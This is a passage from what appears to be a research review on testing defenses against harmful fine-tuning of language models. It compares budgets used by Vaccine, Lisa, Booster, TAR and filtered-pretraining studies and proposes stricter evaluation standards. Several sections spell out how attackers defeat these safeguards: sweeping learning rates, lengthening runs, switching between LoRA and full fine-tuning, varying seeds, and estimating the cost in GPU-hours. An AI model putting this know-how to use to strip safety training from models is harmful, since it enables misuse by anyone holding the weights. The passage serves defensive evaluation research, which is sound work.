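The main argument for using an alignment-stage defense in this setting is that the provider does the extra computation only once, however many customers it serves, whereas Lisa slows every fine-tuning run. But the slowdown is modest. Huang and colleagues measured 125 seconds for 1,000 steps with Lisa and 116 seconds without it.

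### Does screening justify a low poison ratio?

Huang and colleagues justify low poison ratios by arguing that a provider's ordinary screening would catch heavily poisoned files. In the same paper, they say that filtering out all harmful data is almost impossible. Both can be true because a filter can miss individual examples and still flag a file that contains many of them.

The Lisa paper tests such a filter, a moderation model that misses 7.71% of harmful examples. The table gives harmful scores in percent after fine-tuning on files that held 5,000 examples before filtering.

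| Harmful share before filtering | No defense | Lisa | Filter | Filter and Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.2 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
| 100% | 45.5 | 41.3 | 37.2 | 33.8 |

The filter alone does at least as well as Lisa in these tests, and combining the two does best. But the moderation model used as the filter also computes the harmful score. Harmful examples pass the filter when it misclassifies them as safe, so if the fine-tuned model learns to give similar answers, the score may miss those too.

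Screening is also a weak reason to stop at 10%. At the stated miss rate, the filter would flag about 461 of the 500 harmful examples in the first file, or 9% of the customer's upload. A provider would almost certainly notice that unless the filter also flags many harmless examples. With a good filter, the default poison ratio may be harsher than what a provider faces. However, screening only limits how much harmful data reaches the model, so it cannot justify a low learning rate or a short run.

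### What fine-tuning services let customers change

The survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues assumes that customers control only their data. In 2026, the major services also let them change some training settings. OpenAI's reference page *Create fine-tuning job* lists the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, which the customer can set or leave on automatic. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same three settings. For Gemini models, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists the number of epochs, a learning-rate multiplier and the adapter size.

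Thinking Machines' *Tinker* goes much further. Customers write the training loop and the loss function themselves, and the company runs the computation.

| Setting | OpenAI | Google Cloud (Gemini) | Thinking Machines (Tinker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Number or automatic | Number or recommended value | Customer's own loop |
| Learning rate | Multiplier on a default | Multiplier on a default | Set directly |
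| Batch size | Number or automatic | Not offered | Customer's own loop |

Companies recommend their default settings but do not require them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises customers to start with the automatic settings, add one or two epochs if the model does not follow the training data closely enough, and raise the learning-rate multiplier if training does not converge. Following this advice will lead honest customers with difficult tasks to use larger budgets.

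Neither OpenAI's guide nor Google's gives the default learning rate that its multiplier applies to. If the default were 1×10⁻⁵, a multiplier of five would raise it to 5×10⁻⁵. In the LoRA tests by Nguyen and colleagues, that increase raised the harmful score of the model with Booster from 1.4% to 34.5%. The guides state no maximum multiplier, though the providers may reject large ones.

Some of the papers' assumptions are easier to justify. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, and Google Cloud limits the adapter size for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 16, so testing a defense against LoRA is reasonable for these services. The usual 20 epochs are not obviously too few, since OpenAI's sample code uses two.

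The tests fall furthest short on file size. Google accepts up to 10 million text examples for fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the largest file in the Booster experiments has 2,500. Booster's gain was already falling at that size.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which all three papers give as their example, is also closing. OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from new customers on May 7, 2026, and in July it excluded organizations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. The provider setting will still exist after this service closes, but anyone making a claim about that setting needs to name a service and its limits.

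### Could a provider hold every customer to 1×10⁻⁵?

A provider could enforce the papers' learning rate, and customers with easy tasks such as film reviews might not notice. Harder tasks need more training, and some of the papers' own runs on GSM8K and AlpacaEval are longer.

The additional steps take little time. At the speed measured in the Lisa experiments, the 50,000 steps of its GSM8K run would take about 1.6 hours. They also seem to improve accuracy on the customer's task. The undefended Llama2-7B model reached 22.1% accuracy after this run, compared with 16.1% after the 2,000-step run in the Booster experiments, although the longer run also used five times as many examples and a different adapter.

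A provider that keeps the rate low must therefore allow long runs, so a fair test has to include them. Huang and colleagues tested Lisa this way on GSM8K problems mixed with 10% harmful data. Both columns for each model are percentages.

| Defense | Llama2-7B, harmful score | Llama2-7B, accuracy | Mistral-7B, harmful score | Mistral-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 52.3 | 22.1 | 46.9 | 24.3 |
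| Vaccine | 49.6 | 19.1 | 41.1 | 8.9 |
| Lisa | 36.8 | 17.9 | 36.7 | 28.0 |

Lisa lowers the harmful score by 15.5 points on Llama2-7B and 10.2 on Mistral-7B. It reduces accuracy by 4.2 points on Llama2-7B and improves it on Mistral-7B. Vaccine lowers the harmful score by only 2.7 points on Llama2-7B, and when it lowers the score on Mistral-7B, the model also loses most of its mathematical ability. These results support Lisa as a defense for a provider with a fixed low rate and difficult tasks, but give much less support to Vaccine used alone.

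Booster has no comparable result because its longest run is only 7,000 steps. A provider could instead raise the rate and keep runs short, but it would need tests at that rate.

### Are the successful attacks corner cases?

Some of the attacks on RepNoise and TAR that Huang and colleagues describe as corner cases would not be possible for customers of a conventional fine-tuning service, who cannot replace the training code or redesign the warmup.

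Other changes in the experiments by Qi and colleagues can look unusual beside TAR's 28 original tests but are ordinary on a commercial fine-tuning service. One was a different random seed, and Microsoft's service lets customers choose the seed or generates one for them. Another was fine-tuning on harmless data, which is what most customers do. TAR also largely failed against LoRA, the only fine-tuning method Tinker offers.

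The Booster paper blames "the minimal assumption made on the defender's side" for the exposure to such attacks. Assuming so little about later training is an advantage, but it conflicts with the case for a small test budget, which assumes that somebody controls that training. Developers can rely on a provider's limits only if they restrict their claims to providers that enforce such limits.

Alignment-stage defenses are still worth developing for providers, because a defense that fails against larger attacks on its own can still be useful when combined with another, as Vaccine is with Lisa.

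### Who moves last

Publishing the weights changes the order of decisions. Let H(θ, b) be the harmfulness of a model with released weights θ after an attack with budget b. A provider decides on a set B of budgets that its service will accept, and then needs weights that keep

max_{b∈B} H(θ, b)

low. The maximum is taken over B because a customer may choose any permitted setting. If the provider later finds a dangerous combination, it can remove that combination from B, change the defense before the next job, or stop serving the affected model.

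A developer who publishes the weights cannot do any of this, so B contains every attack the attacker has the resources to run. Enlarging B can never lower the maximum harm, so a result for a small B gives only a lower bound on the harm possible under a larger B.

Moving first has a further cost, which a standard inequality expresses:

max_b min_θ H(θ, b) ≤ min_θ max_b H(θ, b).

On the left, the defender knows the attacker's budget and picks the best weights for it, while on the right, the defender commits to the weights first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one defense leaves a model with a harmful score of 10% after a short attack and 60% after a long one, and a second defense leaves it with 60% after the short attack and 10% after the long one. A defender who knows which attack is coming can hold the score to 10%, but one who must choose first faces 60% with either defense, because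 the attacker will pick whichever attack does more damage.

Testing a defense at one known budget favors the defender, who can prepare for the attack it will face, particularly if the developers also tuned the defense against that attack. For example, *TamperBench* tuned Booster against a weak attack, and that version failed against a strong one.

The defender cannot solve this problem by training for longer, because the attacker can train for longer too. Offering fine-tuning as a service does not restore the provider's advantage either if customers can download the fine-tuned model, as they can with Tinker. Tinker fine-tunes open-weight models, so a customer who dislikes its limits could train the same model elsewhere.

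### What each test supports

The papers on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster mostly limit their claims to the provider setting. The Vaccine paper concludes that the method helps in "safeguarding LLM fine-tuning against the potentially harmful user data", and none of the three claims to protect published weights. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that some defenses come from the provider setting, and they test only the parts that a developer can apply before release. The failures they found show that Vaccine and Booster should not be relied on for open weights, but not that either method fails under a provider's tighter limits.

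The mismatch is clearer when researchers test defenses for open weights at small budgets, as in the main comparison in *SDD* and the comparison of T-Vaccine with TAR. These comparisons can show which defense suits a provider that limits fine-tuning to a similar budget, but they cannot rank defenses for a developer who plans to release a model's weights.

Developers of a fine-tuning service can claim resistance within stated limits, but the evidence has to come from the largest budgets the service accepts. In Booster's film-review experiments, where 10% of the examples were harmful, the harmful score was 8.3% with 1,000 examples and 50.9% with 2,500. With the same harmful share and training settings, a provider could cite 8.3% if it accepts at most 1,000 examples, but would have to cite 50.9% if it accepts 2,500. If customers can also raise the learning rate, neither figure applies.

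For published weights, a low score at a small budget is evidence only that the model resists that attack. This may still be useful to a developer who wants to reduce accidental damage by ordinary users, if the test uses the settings those users choose. In its example of LoRA training for an eight-billion-parameter model, Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* sets a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁴, ten times the rate in the default tests. A claim of durability against someone who holds the weights cannot depend on any limit on the learning rate, the length of the run or the choice of weights to train, because nobody can enforce one.

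## What budget would a credible durability claim need?

To claim that published weights are durable, a developer needs to test them with budgets that real attackers would find hard to exceed. Most published tests use far smaller budgets.

### The largest budgets tested so far

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest attacks on a defended model. They removed text related to biological threats from a pretraining dataset and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. The attack used 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran for up to 10,000 steps, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵.

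The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues compare their attack with those in ten earlier papers on recovering hazardous biology knowledge. Four of the ten papers used at most 20 steps, and the longest attack took 3,000. They list a maximum of 500 steps for the TAR paper, but Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues may therefore exceed earlier ones by less than it appears.

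The size of the lead also depends on the unit. The table compares the attack with others from earlier sections. The figure for Qi and colleagues is an upper limit, because it is their largest batch size multiplied by their largest number of steps.

| Attack | Steps | Batch size | Harmful or hazardous examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, default | 2,000 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 |
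| Lisa, mathematics problems | 50,000 | 5 | 25,000 |
| Qi and colleagues, largest settings | 1,000 | 64 | at most 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

Lisa's test ran for the most steps, but it processed less than a sixth as much harmful material as the attack on the filtered models. That attack ran for ten times as many steps as the longest attack by Qi and colleagues, but it may have processed only 2.5 times as many examples.

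O'Brien and colleagues ran their attack four times at the same learning rate, twice with LoRA and twice updating every weight, and plotted the average. In separate tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, a model with filtered pretraining data relearned hazardous biology much faster when the learning rate was tripled. Testing a model for 10,000 steps at one learning rate therefore does not show that it would resist attacks at other rates.

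### Missing knowledge and lost refusals

The 10,000-step result is about knowledge that the model lacks and an attacker has to teach it. It provides little evidence about defenses that protect refusals, such as Vaccine and Booster, because a model that refuses a request often already knows the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this difference on two smaller models from another team, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples for about 1,200 steps. Versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant than versions of the unfiltered one, and they were more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts found in few documents, but not from acquiring general tendencies such as compliance.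 Both models have only 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Filtering also fails when the attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

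### Thousands of examples or hundreds of steps?

Developers of defenses tend to report much more resistance than outside testers find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defenses withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper gave a lower figure of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

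The review compares a number of examples with a number of steps. One pass through 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps with a batch size of 8 but only 157 with a batch size of 64. A developer who reports resistance to 10,000 examples and a tester who breaks the defense in 300 steps may therefore have run attacks of similar length. *TamperBench* repeats the finding but gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the review supports.

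Some of the disagreement is real, since Qi and colleagues broke TAR in a fifth of the steps its developers said it could withstand. But readers can measure such a gap only if both sides state the number of steps, the batch size and the number of distinct examples.

### What an attack costs

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

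Training on one token takes about two operations per parameter for the prediction and four more for the gradient. The estimates below assume that a modern data-center GPU performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, O'Brien and colleagues would have needed about 15,800 GPU-hours to pretrain one of their models on 550 billion tokens, close to the 15,632 they report.

Zloczower and colleagues cut examples off at 512 tokens, so their attack processes at most 3,375 × 8 × 512 = 13.8 million tokens. On a model with eight billion parameters, that takes 6.6×10¹⁷ operations, or about 28 minutes on one GPU. LoRA needs somewhat fewer operations than the formula gives.

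The estimate for the 305-million-token attack on the filtered models is just under nine hours on one GPU. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. If that is the time for each run, a run used about 34 GPU-hours, nearly four times the estimate. If it is the total for all four runs, each used about 8.5 GPU-hours, close to the estimate.

An attacker can therefore run far more steps than the usual tests use, at little expense. The default attack on Booster takes 2,000 steps. In a day, one GPU could run the attack by Zloczower and colleagues for about 176,000 steps at the assumed speed, or about 44,000 at a quarter of that speed.

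Defending can take longer than attacking. In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues needed 1.86 hours to build the defense and 0.10 hours to run the fine-tuning attack, so an attacker could make 18 attempts in the time it took to build the defense once.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large budget. They argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. Casper and colleagues are less sure that the need for data will limit attackers. It probably won't for ordinary harmful requests, because public datasets such as BeaverTails already contain thousands of harmful question-and-answer pairs.

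### Start with an attack that works

Weak tests have also been a problem in research on image classifiers, where attacks make small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. Outside testers broke most of the proposed defenses, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) then set out a checklist for evaluating new ones. The paper warns against following the checklist mechanically, since a useless defense could pass every item. Several of the checks also apply to fine-tuning, with some changes.

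One check is to attack a similar model without the defense and verify that the attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues also recommend strengthening the attack until it succeeds every time, because an attack that never reaches that point may contain a mistake. For harmful fine-tuning, this means strengthening the attack until the undefended model stops getting more harmful. The default attack on Booster does not meet this condition, because it leaves the undefended model's harmfulness at 33.7%, while larger attacks raise it to about 75%.

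Filtered models need a different check, since the unfiltered model already has the knowledge the attacker wants. O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attacks on an unfiltered model with circuit breaking and recovered the suppressed knowledge, so a faulty attack alone does not explain why the attacks failed on the filtered models.

### Vary the learning rate and the trained weights

Evaluators need to sweep the learning rate of a fine-tuning attack from values that do almost nothing to values that ruin the model, because a higher rate doesn't always make the attack stronger. For most settings of an image attack, by contrast, Carlini and colleagues can advise evaluators to choose the stronger value when in doubt.

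*TamperBench* comes close to this standard by searching learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Zloczower and colleagues tested three rates up to 10⁻⁴, and in some of their runs the model was still fully capable at the highest rate.

Evaluators also need to run attacks with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, because neither method is always stronger. The claim should state the LoRA rank and alpha.

Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a defense only with the attack it trained on. For defenses such as TAR and PATCHER, which simulate fine-tuning, some test attacks should use optimizers, schedules and data that the simulation did not include.

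### Double the number of steps

Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether an attack ran for long enough by doubling the number of iterations. If the attack becomes more successful, the original test stopped too early.

Booster fails this check in its own evaluation. When Huang and colleagues increased the fine-tuning file from 1,000 to 2,000 examples, the number of steps also doubled, and the harmful score with Booster rose from 8.3% to 33.6%. The larger file also contained twice as many harmful examples. To separate the two effects, evaluators should double the steps once with the same data and once with more data.

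The rule needs some care when applied to fine-tuning. Extra iterations help an image attack find the most damaging change within a fixed limit, but extra fine-tuning can make a model less harmful, for instance by damaging its ability to write. Evaluators should therefore compare the most harmful usable checkpoint from the shorter run with the most harmful usable checkpoint from either run.

The longer run also needs its own learning-rate schedule. Zloczower and colleagues present their curves, which have 21 checkpoints per run, as an application of the doubling rule. But all the checkpoints share one cosine schedule, which makes updates small near the end, so a separate six-epoch run would be a better test.

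If doubling the steps increases the harm, the evaluator has to double them again. Five doublings from 3,375 steps would bring the total to 108,000, which would take about 15 GPU-hours per run by the estimate above.

A defense can pass the doubling test and still be weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a retest of an image classifier whose reported accuracy under attack was 48.4%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 attack iterations and to 10% with 250, and further iterations made no difference. Repeating the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack on the images still classified correctly lowered it to zero. In fine-tuning, a learning rate that is too low can produce a similar false plateau.

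### Measure capability at every checkpoint

The checkpoint that best suits the attacker may come partway through the run. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B with VAA at their highest learning rate, its StrongREJECT score peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241. Over the run, its capability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Readers need the capability score at the StrongREJECT peak to judge whether the model was still useful then.

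*TamperBench* sets a 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy, a single test that is a reasonable but imperfect guide to general ability. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

A fixed limit can also exclude models that an attacker would still use. In one run on Zephyr with CTRAP, the StrongREJECT score rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of 13%. A 10% limit on capability loss would exclude the final model, even though it kept most of its capability. Publishing the curves for both StrongREJECT and capability lets readers apply their own limit.

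The curves should also include the original model's capability, because a comparison that starts from the defended model would leave out any capability lost to the defense. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, but the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one.

### What an average over the run can hide

Dahlgren and Muhamed's tamper resistance integral sums the product of safety and capability over a run. The published scores fit the 0-to-1 scale only if the integral is divided by the number of steps to give an average.

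Two models can have the same average score even if an attacker would get very different results from them. Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.60 throughout an attack. Model A has a safety score of 0.75 for 300 steps and 0.30 after that, while Model B stays at 0.57. The table shows how their average scores depend on when the evaluator stops.

| Length of attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
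| 300 steps | 0.450 | 0.342 |
| 500 steps | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| 5,000 steps | 0.196 | 0.342 |

At 500 steps, the length Dahlgren and Muhamed use, the models have the same score. Yet an attacker who trains Model A for that long gets a much less safe model than one who trains Model B. The models' ranking at 300 steps is also the reverse of their ranking at 5,000, so a score of this kind means little without the length of the run.

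Dahlgren and Muhamed also average over four attacks with different training data, whereas an attacker would choose the most effective one. They report that their scores are stable when the attack changes, but they varied only the training data and the batch size, not the learning rate or the length of the run. Halving the batch size changed Llama 3.1's score by 0.022, almost as much as the difference between third and sixth place in their ranking.

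A more informative summary would give the highest harmfulness that an attacker can reach within each budget:

H*(b) = the highest harmfulness at any checkpoint, in any run within budget b, where capability is at least c.

This value cannot fall as b grows. A durability claim then states that H*(b) stays below some threshold up to a named budget.

### Repeat the attack and report the worst result

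Because the random seed can decide whether an attack succeeds, evaluators have to repeat it. Suppose an attack fails in all of n independent runs. The highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an attack fails on all five seeds, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, compared with about 7% after 40 straight failures. Five seeds per setting are therefore too few to show that success is rare.

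Evaluators should report the defense's worst run as well as the average. O'Brien and colleagues average two LoRA runs with two full-parameter runs and show the spread around the mean, but an attacker would keep only the most successful of the four.

Carlini and colleagues go further for image classifiers and count an image as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it. An attacker could likewise keep several fine-tuned copies of a model, send each request to all of them and use the best answer. Scoring each test prompt by the most harmful answer from any run would account for this attacker, but it would also include more of the judge's mistakes.

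### State the budget in the claim

According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers can test a security claim only if it specifies what the attacker can do. Stating these limits also protects the developer, since an attack that exceeds them does not disprove the claim. Such an attack may still show that the defense has little practical use.

A claim about published weights could take this form: "We attacked the model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, at seven learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with five seeds per setting and 9,000 harmful examples. No run of up to 6,750 steps produced a model that both scored above 0.10 on StrongREJECT and kept at least 90% of the original model's capability. The same attacks raised the undefended model's StrongREJECT score to 0.80." The scores are invented. A full statement would also give the batch size, optimizer, schedule and LoRA settings.

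The training for such a test would take a modest amount of compute. By the estimate above, 70 runs on the defended model and 70 on the undefended one, of 3,375 steps each, would take about 64 GPU-hours. Repeating the most damaging setting for each model at twice the length, with five seeds, would add about nine GPU-hours. If training ran at a quarter of the assumed speed, the total would be about 300 GPU-hours.

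Testing the checkpoints also takes compute. In Zloczower and colleagues' procedure, a model answers 1,000 prompts at each of 21 checkpoints, with up to 512 tokens per answer. Testing can therefore generate 10.8 million tokens per run, compared with at most 13.8 million in training. Evaluators could save time by running the full test only on the most harmful checkpoints and using fewer prompts for the rest.

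Developers of open-weight models have rarely published tests of this kind. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing it.

### What a passed test leaves open

Even a defense that meets all these conditions may fail against a larger budget or an attack that nobody tried. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a lower bound on the worst possible behavior. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so they think a defense can at best make the attack require more resources than it is worth. Researchers who claim durability also need to explain why having to exceed the tested budget would deter the attackers they are concerned about.

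Attackers can also weaken safeguards without training, for example by directly editing a model's weights or internal activations. Limits on a fine-tuning budget do not cover these changes.

Carlini and colleagues recommend that other researchers retest a defense even if its developers have followed the whole checklist. In 2019, they counted about one paper that retested existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.
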